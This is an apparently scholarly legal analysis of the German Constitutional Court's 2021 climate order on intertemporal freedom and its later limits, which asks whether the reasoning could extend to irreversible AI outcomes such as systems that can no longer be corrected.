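# Applying the German Climate Ruling's Protection of Future Freedom to Irreversible AI Outcomes

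## The 2021 German climate ruling

In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The ruling is commonly called *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants. The court left the Act's emission limits up to 2030 in force, but held that parliament had violated the complainants' fundamental rights, because the emissions allowed in the 2020s could make much harsher restrictions necessary in the 2030s, and the Act contained no adequate plan for that period.

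The complainants won on the argument that the state would later have to impose climate measures that restricted their freedom. The court rejected their claim about the damage that a warmer climate may do to their health and property, although most people would expect a climate case to depend on that damage.

The ruling concerns only greenhouse gases, but it describes a more general pattern, in which a law spares people some restrictions now but permanently uses up options and leaves less freedom for later. Some outcomes that people fear from artificial intelligence look similar, such as AI systems that nobody can correct or switch off any more, or political choices that later voters have the formal right to make but cannot make in practice. Whether the argument carries over to these outcomes is an open question. No court or legal scholar appears to have tried to apply it, so anyone who does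 must distinguish between settled German law, scholarly opinion and their own new arguments.

### The complainants and the 2019 Act

Four complaints reached the court. Eleven people in Germany and two environmental associations filed the oldest in 2018, before the Act existed, objecting that the state was doing too little about climate change. They extended it to the Act in June 2020. Ten German minors brought another complaint. Nine people living on German islands or near the coast brought a third; most were adolescents and young adults, and some feared for a family farm or hotel. The fourth came from twelve people living in Bangladesh and three in Nepal, who argued that their countries are especially exposed to climate change and that German emissions contribute to it. The Bundestag (the federal parliament) and the Federal Government told the court that the complaints were inadmissible.

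The Act of 12 December 2019 required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. An annex translated this target into yearly emission limits for six sectors. Transport could emit 150 million tonnes in 2020 and 95 million in 2030. The Act also named greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050 as a long-term goal, meaning that Germany would then emit no more than forests, soils and other sinks absorb.

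The Act contained very little about the years between 2030 and 2050. It required the government to issue a single ordinance, in 2025, setting falling yearly emission amounts for some further period. If the Bundestag did not consider the ordinance within six sitting weeks, the Act treated it as having agreed. An earlier government plan had called for a cut of at least 70% by 2040, but the Act did not include that target. *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* (Bodle and Sina, 2021) notes that targets for the years after 2030 were dropped from the bill during the legislative process.

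### The constitutional concepts

In a constitutional complaint, a person asks the Federal Constitutional Court to find that the state has violated their fundamental rights under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Complainants must rely on their own rights, and the law they challenge must affect them presently, individually and directly. It need not affect them more than anyone else, and the court held that climate policy's effect on practically everyone did not prevent individuals from complaining. Nobody can bring a complaint on behalf of people not yet born, because they do not yet have fundamental rights. The two associations' complaints were inadmissible because German law does not let them sue as "advocates of nature".

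Fundamental rights are mainly defensive rights, which forbid the state to interfere with a person's freedom without justification. To be justified, a restriction must usually be proportionate: it must serve a legitimate aim and help achieve it, there must be no milder means that would work equally well, and the burden on the individual must not be out of proportion to the public benefit.

The same rights can also oblige the state to act. Under its duty of protection, the state must guard life, health and property against dangers from other sources, including pollution and natural hazards. Courts give parliament more leeway here because it can meet a duty to protect in many ways, whereas a defensive right requires the state to stop doing something specific. The Federal Constitutional Court finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are manifestly unsuitable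 or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal of protection.

Article 20a requires the state, "mindful also of its responsibility toward future generations", to protect the natural foundations of life. It was added to the Basic Law in 1994, outside the catalogue of fundamental rights, and individuals cannot base a complaint on it. The judges held that Article 20a binds parliament, that courts can review parliament's compliance, and that it requires the state to take climate action and eventually reach climate neutrality. Some commentators had earlier dismissed the provision as constitutional poetry, as Aust (2022) recalls in *Climate Protection Act Case, Order of the First Senate*.

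The judges also held that an interference with a fundamental right is justified only if it is compatible with Article 20a. A complainant who can show an interference with their own freedom can therefore have the court review whether it complies with Article 20a, although they could not bring a complaint based on that article alone.

The court took its limit on warming from parliament rather than setting one itself. Parliament had written the target of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, into the Act, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The court treated this target as parliament's own definition of what Article 20a requires and held parliament to it until it openly changes the target by legislation. The obligation does not have absolute priority and must be balanced against other constitutional interests, though its weight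 grows as climate change advances.

### What the court decided

The claim based on the duty of protection failed. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote that a state would breach this duty if it did nothing to limit climate change and relied only on adaptation measures such as dykes and cooler cities, or if it cut emissions without aiming for neutrality. Germany had done neither, since it had adopted a neutrality goal and fixed emission amounts up to 2030. The court also could not rule out that adaptation would keep the remaining dangers to health tolerable. Two studies predicted that existing policies would cut emissions by only 51% or 52.2% by 2030 instead of the required 55%, but this did not help the complainants because the government still had time to close the gap.

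The court left open whether Germany owes the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal any duty of protection, and said that Germany would not have breached one in any case. These complainants could not use the argument from future freedom either, because they do not live in Germany, where harsh climate measures in the 2030s will restrict people. Aust sees this as a direct consequence of how the court built the argument. Anyone who wants to reuse it has to find complainants whom the later restrictions will affect.

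The complainants living in Germany won on that argument. The court held that fundamental rights protect freedom over time, and that the Act had shifted too much of the burden of cutting emissions onto the years after 2030 without precautions to soften it. The judges declared the provisions on the 2030 target and the yearly emission amounts unconstitutional only insofar as rules were missing on how the targets should continue from 2031.

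The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, published with the ruling on 29 April 2021, identifies three faults in the existing rule. The rule required only one plan, in 2025, and did not oblige the government to draw up others at set intervals or to make them reach far enough ahead. A plan made in 2025 might already be too late for industry and households to adjust. Parliament also could not leave so important a matter to the government without setting the yearly amounts, or at least the criteria for them, by statute.

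The court found the planning rule inadequate regardless of who issues the plan, because people need early and specific notice of which activities will have to change. Aust describes the holding as, at first glance, a technical one about the division of labour between parliament and government, which slightly understates its scope.

The court ordered a modest remedy. It gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to regulate emissions after 2030 and left the challenged provisions in force in the meantime, including all the emissions they allowed up to 2030. All eight judges agreed on the decision.

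### The carbon budget

The case depends on the physics of CO2, which stays in the atmosphere for so long that it accumulates on any timescale relevant to people. The temperature rises roughly in line with the total CO2 that humanity has emitted, so a temperature limit can be converted into an amount of CO2. The remaining carbon budget is the amount that can still be emitted while keeping warming below a chosen limit with a chosen probability.

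The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that summarises climate research, had put the global budget from 2018 at 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 1,170 gigatonnes for 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment, which advises the government, used the IPCC's figures to calculate a national share. It chose a limit of 1.75°C, kept the 67% probability, and gave Germany 1.1% of the global budget, matching its share of the world's population in 2016. This gave Germany 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards. Some complainants had used a much stricter figure of 3.465 gigatonnes.

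The Federal Constitutional Court then compared the 6.7 with what the Act allowed. The yearly amounts in the annex come to about 7 gigatonnes up to 2030, but in "CO2 equivalent", a unit that also counts methane and other gases which the budget leaves out. CO2 makes up some 88% of German emissions. So:

- 7 × 0.88 ≈ 6.2 gigatonnes of CO2 allowed up to 2030
- 6.7 − 6.2 ≈ 0.5 gigatonnes left afterwards

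The court spoke more cautiously of "a good 6" gigatonnes used and less than 1 left. At the emission levels expected for 2031, the remainder would barely last another year, but climate neutrality was not due until 2050. If anything, this estimate favours the Act. The annex gives no energy figures for most years, so the court used a round total of 7 gigatonnes. Filling the gaps with a straight line brings the total for 2020 to 2030 to about 7.4 gigatonnes, which would leave less than 0.2. The annex also omits land use and Germany's share of international aviation and shipping.

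On these numbers one might expect the judges to have struck down the amounts for the 2020s. They declined, and the main reason was the size of the possible errors. The IPCC had published its own list for the global budget:

| Source of uncertainty | Possible change to the global budget |
|---|---|
| How strongly the climate responds to emissions | 400 gigatonnes more or less |
| How much warming has already occurred | 250 gigatonnes more or less |
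| Future cuts in gases other than CO2 | 250 gigatonnes more or less |
| Gases from thawing permafrost and from wetlands | up to 100 gigatonnes less |

These amounts are very large relative to the global budget of 420 gigatonnes for 1.5°C. Germany's 1.1% share of the 400 gigatonnes in the top row alone is 4.4 gigatonnes, two thirds of the national budget.

Deriving a German budget from the global one adds a problem that better measurement would not solve. Dividing by population is only one defensible method, and Article 20a does not prescribe any, though the court added that Germany may not simply pick its share at will. Germany might also buy surplus reductions from other countries or one day remove CO2 from the air on a large scale, but nobody could say how much either would yield. The temperature target, "well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C", is also a range, and with a limit somewhere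 between 1.75°C and 2°C the Act's path no longer looked impossible. Even on the Advisory Council's figure, the emissions allowed by the Act would nearly exhaust the budget by 2030 but not exceed it. The judges concluded that 6.7 gigatonnes could not serve as an exact limit and that they could not establish a violation of Article 20a.

The Federal Constitutional Court still gave the estimate weight, because its errors run in both directions and the true budget could just as well be smaller. Where irreversible harm is possible, Article 20a obliges parliament to consider even mere indications of it, provided they are reliable enough. The court held that the IPCC's figures met this standard because of the quality control behind them. That was enough for the claim about future freedom, since a significant risk of unbearable restrictions in the 2030s obliged parliament to take precautions. The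 complainants did not have to prove that the restrictions would come. The court found the estimate too uncertain to strike down the emission amounts for the 2020s, but used it to help show that leaving the 2030s unplanned was unconstitutional. Anyone who wants to extend the ruling to a danger that is harder to measure than CO2 will rely heavily on this reasoning.

### Changes to the Act since 2021

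The Bundestag passed an amendment before the deadline, on 24 June 2021, eight weeks after the court had published its decision. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, followed a day later. According to the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia's page *Federal Climate Change Action Act*, the new targets are emissions cuts of at least 65% by 2030 and at least 88% by 2040, compared with 1990, and neutrality by 2045, with yearly reduction targets up to 2040. Parliament went beyond the ruling by raising the 2030 target from 55%, which the judges had let stand when they asked for a path after 2030.

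The latest amendment to the Act, which parliament's research service dates to 15 July 2024 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026), changed how the government must enforce the path. The 65% target remains, and each new government must now present a climate programme one year into the legislative term, according to the environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium). But the pressure on individual sectors has eased. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2025), an environmental association with its own constitutional complaint against the Act, says the yearly amounts for each sector are now only symbolic. The association is a party to the dispute, though it also cites an internal economics ministry assessment that the reform had in effect abolished each sector's responsibility.

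The government now has to correct course only after an overshoot in two consecutive years. According to a July 2026 brief published by Germanwatch (2026), another environmental organisation, this rule does not oblige the government to react even though the Council of Experts on Climate Change, which checks the official projections, expects Germany to miss its target for 2021 to 2030. Further briefs against the 2024 amendment, including one by the lawyer Heß (2026), were reaching the Constitutional Court in May 2026.

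The targets remain law, and the Federal Administrative Court confirmed in January 2026 that they are binding (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023*, 2026). But Germany may miss them without greater efforts, according to the government's latest climate report, which the Bundestag summarised in November 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Klimaschutzbericht 2025 vorgelegt*, 2026).

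In July 2026 n-tv's *Industrievertreter und CDU-Vereinigung rütteln am Klimaziel 2045* (2026) reported calls from parts of industry, the trade unions and the conservative CDU to soften Germany's 2045 climate target to relieve the economy, and dpa-AFX's *Forderungen nach Verschiebung des deutschen Klimaziels 2045* (2026) put the proposed delay at five years. Parliament may change its climate goals, but under the 2021 order it must justify weakening them under Article 20a, unless new and well-supported research shows that warming does less damage than scientists now fear.

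## The court's argument step by step

The complainants living in Germany won on one claim, that the Climate Change Act endangered their freedom after 2030. The Federal Constitutional Court set out its reasoning on this claim twice, first when it decided whether they could complain at all (paragraphs 116 to 134 of the order) and again when it decided whether they were right (from paragraph 182). The judges did not number their steps or offer them as a test for other fields, but the argument breaks down into six:

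1. A law in force today permits something that uses up later options (123, 187).
2. Nobody can undo the effect afterwards (119, 130).
3. The constitution itself will compel the state to act later (120, 187).
4. Less time and fewer alternatives will make the later restrictions harsher (121, 186).
5. The distribution of freedom between now and later must be proportionate as seen from today, while the state can still change course (192–194).
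6. The law lacks precautions to soften the later burden, in this case a timely and transparent path for emissions (244–254).

Steps 1 to 4 establish what the judges called an advance interference-like effect (*eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*), which means that a present law legally and irreversibly determines part of how far the state will restrict freedom later. Once a complainant has shown such an effect, the state has to justify it. Steps 5 and 6 explain why Germany could not justify the effect of its law.

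### From a present law to a later restriction

The state does not own most of the cars, power stations and factories that emit CO2, so the complainants needed a reason to hold a law responsible. The judges found one in the Act's emission amounts, which determine how much of the remaining carbon budget people may use by 2030 and so help to cause the later restrictions.

Winter (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effect of Fundamental Rights*, notes that the same court rejected a comparable argument about sulphur dioxide and dying forests in 1998. The court reasoned that a state that regulates a polluting activity limits the pollution rather than enabling it. Winter thinks the Climate Change Act is different because it sets permitted quantities of emissions and allots them to sectors. In his view, the state thereby grants an entitlement to emit and is responsible for the consequences.

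The judges did not require warming to be absolutely permanent to count as irreversible. They called the warming effect of CO2 "largely" irreversible "as things currently stand", since nobody knows how to remove CO2 from the air on a large scale. Katharina Kotulla and Michael Kotulla object in *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Klimaschutz* (2022) that a finding tied to current knowledge is only a snapshot. That is true, but a court can only rule on the knowledge it has, and the carbon budget may be gone by the time anyone is certain.

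The argument depends mainly on the claim that the constitution will compel the state to act. Suppose Germany has nearly exhausted its carbon budget by 2031. Parliament could not then decide to carry on as before, because Article 20a obliges it to stop warming at the chosen limit. It could allow further emissions only where the freedom they make possible outweighs climate protection, and the judges expected that freedom to count for less and less as the climate warms. The pressure to cut emissions would begin before the budget ran out, because the judges thought it neither responsible nor realistic to let emissions continue unchecked and then suddenly demand climate neutrality.

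In paragraph 117, the judges explained why the complainants could not simply wait until the 2030s to challenge harsh measures, even though they will still have fundamental rights then. The state may never impose unreasonable burdens, but what counts as reasonable depends partly on how urgent climate action has become. A general driving ban that a court would have struck down in 2021 might be lawful in 2035, if by then nothing milder would keep warming within the limit. A complaint brought at that point could fail even though the ban was harsh and an earlier parliament could have avoided it.

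That is why it mattered that the effect exists "not only de facto but also de jure" (187). Almost any law reduces somebody's later options in practice. A motorway takes up land for decades, and cheap petrol encourages people to settle far from their work. If such effects were enough, people could challenge nearly every policy as an interference with their future freedom. It would also be hard to attribute a later restriction to the present law, because a later parliament could have chosen differently.

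In the climate case, the later parliament has much less choice. The emissions of the 2020s and the duty to protect the climate together determine much of what it must do, so the judges could treat the present law almost as if it already contained part of the restriction. They did not call the law an interference, and no authority had yet forbidden the complainants anything, but they demanded the same kind of justification that an interference requires.

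The argument about time concerns how harsh the restrictions will be. The judges conceded that Germany would have to end nearly all activities that emit CO2 at some point anyway (186), so the complainants could not object to that as such. But if the transition started late, they would lose freedom that an early start would have preserved. The order uses transport as its example. If a CO2-neutral transport system already exists, along with factories that can build its vehicles without emissions, a ban on all other transport restricts people little. Without such a system, the same ban takes away much of their mobility. Building the alternatives takes years, and a small remaining CO2 budget leaves less time to do it, especially if emissions are still high when the restrictions begin.

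Kotulla and Kotulla reply that technical progress may spare people any special burden later, and that the present generation may already be carrying the heaviest part of the effort. They accuse the court of ignoring this possibility, which is unfair because this part of the court's argument depends on whether alternatives will be ready in time, and the judges did not claim to know. They also wrongly put the fall in emissions since 1990 at 55%, which was the Act's target for 2030. The order gives a fall of somewhat more than 40% by 2020, partly due to the pandemic.

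### Judging the distribution from today

When the judges examined whether the state could justify this effect, the Act passed the review under Article 20a but failed on proportionality.

An ordinary proportionality test weighs a restriction against its public benefit. The judges instead compared the burdens on people at different times. They held that one generation may not use up large parts of the CO2 budget while making a fairly small effort, if the next must then cut its emissions drastically and lose much of its freedom (192). Winter notes that they never named the public interest they were weighing against those burdens, and infers that it is the present generation's interest in using fossil energy. The judges also did not examine the job losses and high costs that early action might cause, which could have counted in the Act's favour.

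In 2035 a drastic ban might be the only way left to obey the constitution, and so be justified. But in 2021 parliament could still avoid that situation, so the judges assessed the effects on later freedom from the perspective of 2021 (192).

The complainants could not establish that unreasonable losses were bound to occur, and in paragraph 194 the court explains why they still won. If a law accepts the risk of a serious impairment of fundamental rights, those rights may require parliament to design the law so that the risk stays as small as possible. The court took this principle from a 1978 decision on nuclear power. It added that proportionality protects people before a burden becomes unbearable, since the state must treat freedom with respect at every stage.

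The missing precaution was a plan for future emission limits. The judges reasoned that if parliament announces early how little transport may emit from a certain year, manufacturers have a reason to develop alternatives, and people can consider the change when choosing a career or a place to work. The cut then restricts their freedom much less when it takes effect.

The court did not require a fixed path to 2050, because nobody can predict technology that far ahead and a premature plan might waste opportunities. At the other extreme, the wording of the 2019 rule would have let the government plan for as little as two one-year periods, as Kotulla and Kotulla report from the German text.

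### Complainants who are already alive

The whole argument rests on the rights of living people. The complainants spoke for themselves rather than for the unborn (109), arguing that they would be living in Germany after 2030 and would have to bear the restrictions.

The complainants still had to show that the Act affected them presently, individually and directly, although no restrictions would take effect for another ten years. The judges held that it affected them presently because the current law already contained the risk of these restrictions, its effect was irreversible, and a complaint in the 2030s might come too late (130). They held that it affected the complainants individually because they could expect to live through the measures themselves, even if practically everyone else in Germany would too (131). The legal scholar Mathias Hong defends this last point in Verfassungsblog's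 *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) by arguing that a bomb that kills everyone in a town violates each inhabitant's right to life.

It was harder to show that the Act affected the complainants directly. A law normally affects someone directly only if no further legal act is needed, and here the restrictions would require new legislation. The judges accepted the complaint because the existing Act had already set those restrictions in motion irreversibly (133). They were stricter about the rule that empowered the government to set emission amounts for the years after 2030, holding that it did not yet affect the complainants' rights to health and property because the complainants could still challenge a bad ordinance once the government had issued it (111). The gaps in that rule did decide the case, but only because they left the emission amounts for the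 2020s without the necessary precautions.

Hong points out that the right protects people of any age who will still be alive when the restrictions come, although younger people will benefit more often and for longer. People born later have weaker protection. The state's duty to protect life and health extends to them, but as an objective duty, which binds the state without giving anyone a right to enforce it (146).

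### Why this claim succeeded and the duty of protection failed

Both claims attacked the same emission amounts on largely the same facts. The results differed partly because the court reviews one kind of claim more strictly than the other. Mosbacher (2023), in *Die Grundrechte zwischen Eingriffsabwehrrecht und Schutzpflicht*, a seminar paper by a law student in Bochum, notes that the court usually reviews duties of protection leniently, but in a few cases has required an effective minimum of protection, based on carefully established facts and defensible assessments. Even this stricter review leaves parliament more room than the test for interferences does. Mosbacher therefore calls the advance interference-like effect the "door opener" of the decision, since it brought the Act under the test for interferences.

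Adaptation counted against the claim about health, since measures such as dykes can protect people from floods, but it did not answer the claim about freedom, because it can't protect people from later laws that forbid driving or heating with gas.

The court also found the carbon budget too uncertain to hold the emission amounts themselves unconstitutional, but reliable enough to show a significant risk to future freedom. Winter says the court was inconsistent because it called the budget uncertain when examining the duties of protection and Article 20a, but treated the German figure as conclusive when examining proportionality.

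The order answers part of this criticism. In paragraph 246, the judges state that the permitted emissions will considerably reduce the remaining budget, whatever its exact size, and in paragraph 247 they acknowledge that the budget might be larger or smaller than the estimate. They used the figure as evidence of a danger, not as a limit that Germany had crossed. Winter's criticism still applies to how they described that danger, because the prospect of a budget that would barely last another year after 2030 comes directly from the Advisory Council's number.

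Most complainants had asked the court to protect their health, occupation and property. In Winter's words, the court "made them ask" for protection of their freedom to consume energy, and this was the claim that succeeded. Only the oldest of the four complaints had explicitly discussed the later restrictions in terms of freedom in general. The judges raised the point themselves in the other three, relying on their practice of reviewing every fundamental right relevant to the subject of a complaint (127). Winter adds that the complainants were happy with this because it led to the stricter emission cuts they wanted.

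### The narrow and the broad reading

It is less clear whether the argument would work if the constitution did not force the later parliament to act. The order contains support for two answers, which can be called the narrow and the broad reading, though German lawyers have no settled names for them.

On the narrow reading, a burden shift counts only if the constitution itself will compel the state to impose the later restrictions. The court refers to effects that are legal and "not just" factual (paragraph 118), and it traces the later restrictions to constitutional law (120, 187). When it describes what the intertemporal guarantee of freedom protects against, it mentions the reduction burdens that Article 20a imposes (183). Mosbacher's two criteria for the advance effect are accordingly a constitutional duty on parliament to act and a sufficient probability of later interferences.

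The court has since moved further in this direction. A later decision, quoted in Hong's Verfassungsblog essay, calls the restrictions "legally inevitable". According to Calliess (2023), in *Der Klimabeschluss des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, the judges clarified in January 2022 that the argument works only against a legislature subject to an at least roughly discernible emissions budget.

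On the broad reading, any disproportionate distribution of chances of freedom over time can count. The best support for this reading is a sentence in paragraph 183, repeated in the headnotes, which says that the Basic Law requires the state under certain conditions to safeguard freedom over time and to spread opportunities for freedom proportionately across generations. The sentence does not mention the climate. Paragraph 122 also cites earlier cases about the right to vote, and the rule against leaving a drastic burden to the next generation comes from the principle of proportionality, which applies to every restriction of a fundamental right.

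Mosbacher mentions social insurance and public debt as fields where the argument might also apply. *Climate Protection Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (Max-Planck-Institut für Sozialrecht und Sozialpolitik, 2023) introduces an essay by Ulrich Becker on whether the ruling creates concrete obligations for the welfare state.

The narrow reading fits the order better. The general sentence in paragraph 183 applies only "under certain conditions", and the only conditions the judges described were those of the climate case, including the constitutional duty to act. A lawyer bringing a new case would probably have to identify such a duty. The court could adopt the broad reading in the future, but the 2021 decision did not depend on it.

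Even on the narrow reading, the compulsion came mainly from Article 20a, though the judges added that the duties to protect life, health and property reinforce it (117, 246). They did not decide whether a duty of protection could compel later restrictions by itself. This matters for dangers outside Article 20a, which covers the natural foundations of life and animals but not technology as such. Most of the feared AI outcomes probably fall outside it. Parliament can usually choose among many ways of fulfilling a duty of protection, so it is hard to show today that any particular restriction will become inevitable.

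### The dispute over the construction

Critics suspect that the advance interference-like effect is really a duty of protection. On this view, the judges could not find a breach of the duty to protect health, so they presented much the same complaint as an interference with freedom and applied the stricter test. The ruling gives this suspicion some support. The court told parliament to pass a law, which is what a duty of protection typically requires, and the later restrictions are inevitable only because the state must protect the climate and people's health. Mosbacher also objects that the court failed to distinguish between fundamental rights as limits on state interference and as duties on the state to protect.

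In his Verfassungsblog essay, Hong rejects the charge that the judges simply invented the right. He argues that the court discovered a new function of fundamental rights, somewhere between a defensive right and a duty of protection. Like a duty of protection, it requires parliament to act. But a duty of protection guards against dangers from outside the state, whereas here the danger comes from the state itself. Parliament must act now to spare people a later state intervention that the constitution would otherwise demand. Hong adds that how someone arrives at an idea does not determine whether good reasons support it.

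Two cases support Hong's view that the freedom claim is distinct from the health claim, because they show that each can exist without the other. If the constitution allowed the state to let the climate warm without limit, the danger to health would remain, but nobody would have to fear climate restrictions required by the constitution. If adaptation made warming tolerable for people's health while Article 20a still required climate neutrality, the health claim would fail, but the fear of harsh restrictions would remain. The court thought that Germany might well be in this second position. The critics are right, though, that the new right depends on some other duty that makes the later restrictions necessary.

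Hong accepts this dependence. He describes three levels of protection: the right to future freedom, the same right combined with Article 20a, and the traditional duty to protect life, health and property. The court found a violation only at the first level. But in Hong's account, the duties at the other two levels create the threat to freedom, so they were essential to the result even though the state had not breached them.

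In *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, Behrendt (2024) argues that fundamental rights cannot themselves have an intertemporal dimension and calls this part of the court's reasoning "not conceptually viable". She says protection over time arises only in the legal relationships that fundamental rights establish, between individuals and the state or among individuals. She does not want less protection, and thinks the court's mistake obscures the state's duties towards future rights holders, which in her view rest fully on fundamental rights. She also thinks no court can avoid the question of whether such duties exist.

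The disagreement may change little for the complainants who won. They already had rights against the German state in 2021, so one can describe their case as resting on a duty within an existing legal relationship and reach the same result. Behrendt's objection matters more for people who are not yet born. The judges could leave the unborn aside because living complainants would still be alive in the 2030s. In a case about a danger that arises only after everyone now living has died, the court would have to answer her question.

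Another objection is that the argument is circular. The court measured the Climate Change Act against a temperature limit in the same Act, and an ordinary statute cannot normally serve as the standard for its own constitutionality. Winter answers that the provision containing the limit has "quasi-constitutional status" because parliament used it to carry out its mandate under Article 20a. Calliess takes a similar view and describes a kind of "freedom budget" up to 2050, which follows from Germany's share of the remaining CO2. He finds the court's use of climate science convincing, but says he may be biased because he sat until 2020 on the Advisory Council whose figures the judges used. He also lists an earlier comment of his own among those critical of the new construction.

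Kotulla and Kotulla argue that the budget cannot have this rank, because the Basic Law contains neither a temperature limit nor a quantity of CO2, and parliament can change its climate target by an ordinary statute. The court also allowed parliament to set reduction targets without first working out how much Germany may still emit in total (218). They conclude that the budget can offer rough guidance at most, and certainly cannot justify restrictions on freedom.

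The court gave no constitutional rank to any specific figure for the remaining CO2 budget. The constitution requires parliament to stop warming at a limit that parliament itself has chosen, and which it may weaken only for reasons that hold up under Article 20a. Any such limit means that only a finite amount of CO2 can still be emitted, even if nobody knows exactly how much, so emissions today reduce what the constitution will allow later. The argument is weaker in a field where parliament has not committed itself to any limit, because a court would have to invent one.

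The two critics also dislike the new term "interference-like". They ask what it can mean if not interference, and suspect that the court has just widened the old concept. That may be so, but the concept had already widened before 2021. As Mosbacher explains, it now covers any state conduct that makes protected behaviour harder, or partly or wholly impossible. The new element is the gap of ten years or more between the law and the loss of freedom.

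Their more serious worry is that people living now will lose freedom. If the state may restrict freedom today to preserve it for later, they argue, it can use forecasts to justify many new restrictions. The order itself restricted nobody's emissions before 2031, and any new restriction would have to pass its own proportionality test. But the worry is plausible, because parliament tightened the 2030 target within months of the order.

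Kotulla and Kotulla finally ask how anyone could measure whether burdens are divided fairly between generations, and whether fairness requires equal burdens or allows heavier ones for people living now. The court gave no formula and left parliament to decide how much each period should bear. It objected to a distribution so one-sided that it risked an emergency stop after 2030.

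## Limits set by later rulings and attempts to extend the argument

After the 2021 ruling, a group of mostly young complainants made the same argument against Germany's federal states. Five of their eleven complaints challenged existing state climate laws. The other six objected that a state parliament had passed no law setting out how far and how fast emissions must fall. On 18 January 2022, three judges of the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously refused to admit any of the complaints (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2022).

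### The missing budget of the federal states

The judges agreed that the states must protect the climate, because Article 20a binds them too and Germany could not reach its national targets without their help. But neither the Basic Law nor federal law limits the total CO2 that Bavaria or Saxony may still emit. The federal parliament could divide the national effort among the states, or divide it among sectors such as transport and industry and give the states no quotas. So a tonne emitted in Bavaria does not use up part of a fixed Bavarian amount, and the constitution does not oblige Bavaria in particular to emit a tonne less later.

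The judges turned this into a condition. A law has an advance interference-like effect only if the legislature that passed it must itself keep within an emissions budget that is at least roughly known. They reasoned that if the remaining amount of CO2 is roughly known, every tonne allowed now reduces what the state can allow later by one tonne. Without such an amount, nobody can say that the challenged law makes any particular restriction inevitable.

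The budget must also be binding. The Federal Constitutional Court's English press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022), identifies the missing element as a reduction amount that the states must respect "even to the detriment of protected fundamental freedoms". A forecast or a voluntary goal would presumably not be enough.

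In *Die Klimafolgeentscheidungen des BVerfG*, a law student's seminar paper from Bayreuth, Geiger finds the court's 2021 and 2022 decisions inconsistent. In 2021 the court worked with a German share calculated by population, although no treaty prescribes that method, but in 2022 it refused to calculate shares for the states because no law prescribes a method. Geiger suspects a practical motive. The court can hold the federal parliament responsible if the states together emit too much, but it has no power over the rest of the world, so it needs somebody in Germany to answer for the German share.

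The judges treated the national and state levels differently because the Paris Agreement calls for a contribution from each country and the Climate Change Act sets national reduction targets, while individual states had no comparable obligation. This explains why Germany has a budget and Bavaria has none, but not why Germany's budget should be based on its population, and Geiger is right on that point.

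On its face, the condition excludes most fields outside climate policy, including AI. No law fixes a total amount of AI risk that Germany may accept, so a complaint would probably fail before the court weighed present against future freedom. However, the judges wrote in paragraph 4 that the effect requires a budget "here" (*hier*), which a lawyer could take to mean "in climate cases". In another field, something other than a budget might then suffice, provided it made a later restriction legally inevitable and roughly foreseeable. This reading is possible but not the obvious one, since the judges repeated the condition in paragraph 10 without that word. Only three judges took part, though, and the full Senate of eight could relax the condition.

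The condition also limits which legislature a complainant can challenge. Any later duty to act must fall on the same legislature that made the present law. Because the EU already regulates AI, the German parliament could argue, much as the states might have done, that any later duty to impose restrictions would fall on somebody else.

Some complainants had argued that a legislature can also cause an advance effect by failing to limit emissions. The judges left this question open in the order because the complaints failed anyway. Most complaints about AI would have to rely on this possibility, since they would challenge the lack of a rule rather than a law that allots quantities of something.

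The judges also named the duties to protect life, health and property, alongside Article 20a, as sources of the obligation to cut emissions. As in 2021, they did not say whether those duties would be enough on their own.

They also answered critics who say the new right is really a duty of protection. They conceded that the two overlap, but argued that the right is defensive because a complainant is asking the state to soften its own later interferences. In an AI case, a complainant must therefore point to restrictions that the state itself will impose. Harm caused by an AI system or its developer would fall under the ordinary duty of protection, which courts review leniently.

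### The speed limit

Two people then sought a general speed limit on Germany's motorways, complaining that the country was doing too little about emissions from transport. The court dismissed their complaint on 15 December 2022 (1 BvR 2146/22).

According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Individuals v. Germany*, the complainants had not shown that transport was using up its permitted emissions so fast that considerable restrictions of freedom would follow by the end of the decade. Nor had they shown why the additional cuts had to come from a speed limit. Both points rest on a rule from the January order, which Geiger also finds in this decision. A complainant must in principle challenge the total emissions the state currently permits, because only the total can shift an excessive burden onto the future. Parliament may decide where to cut emissions, so it can offset higher emissions from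 cars with lower emissions from power stations.

Verfassungsblog's *Warum es nicht weiterhilft jedes klimaschädliche Gesetz an Art 20a GG* defends this approach, treating climate protection as a conflict over distribution, comparable to taxation. Article 20a requires only that total emissions stay at a level compatible with the climate target and does not forbid any particular emission, so it is hard to judge how much the lack of a speed limit, for example, matters.

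Geiger applies the same reasoning beyond motorways, to local development plans and other administrative decisions. However harmful a single plan may be, a claimant can hardly prove that it endangers the national budget, because the authorities could compensate elsewhere. By his account, no administrative court has yet used the advance effect to order more climate protection or to strike down a legal act.

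AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget, so a complainant has no total to challenge. Someone who objects that Germany lacks a particular rule on AI will be told that parliament could achieve the same protection in another way, and will have to show that the existing rules as a whole shift the burden into the future.

There may still be an exception, because the judges wrote that a complaint must "in principle" concern the total, and that single acts or omissions "regularly" cannot shift the burden. Geiger infers two requirements for a case about one measure. The constitution would have to make the later restrictions fall on precisely the area that the measure concerns, and the measure would have to be the only one that could prevent them. He cannot think of a climate case that meets both requirements.

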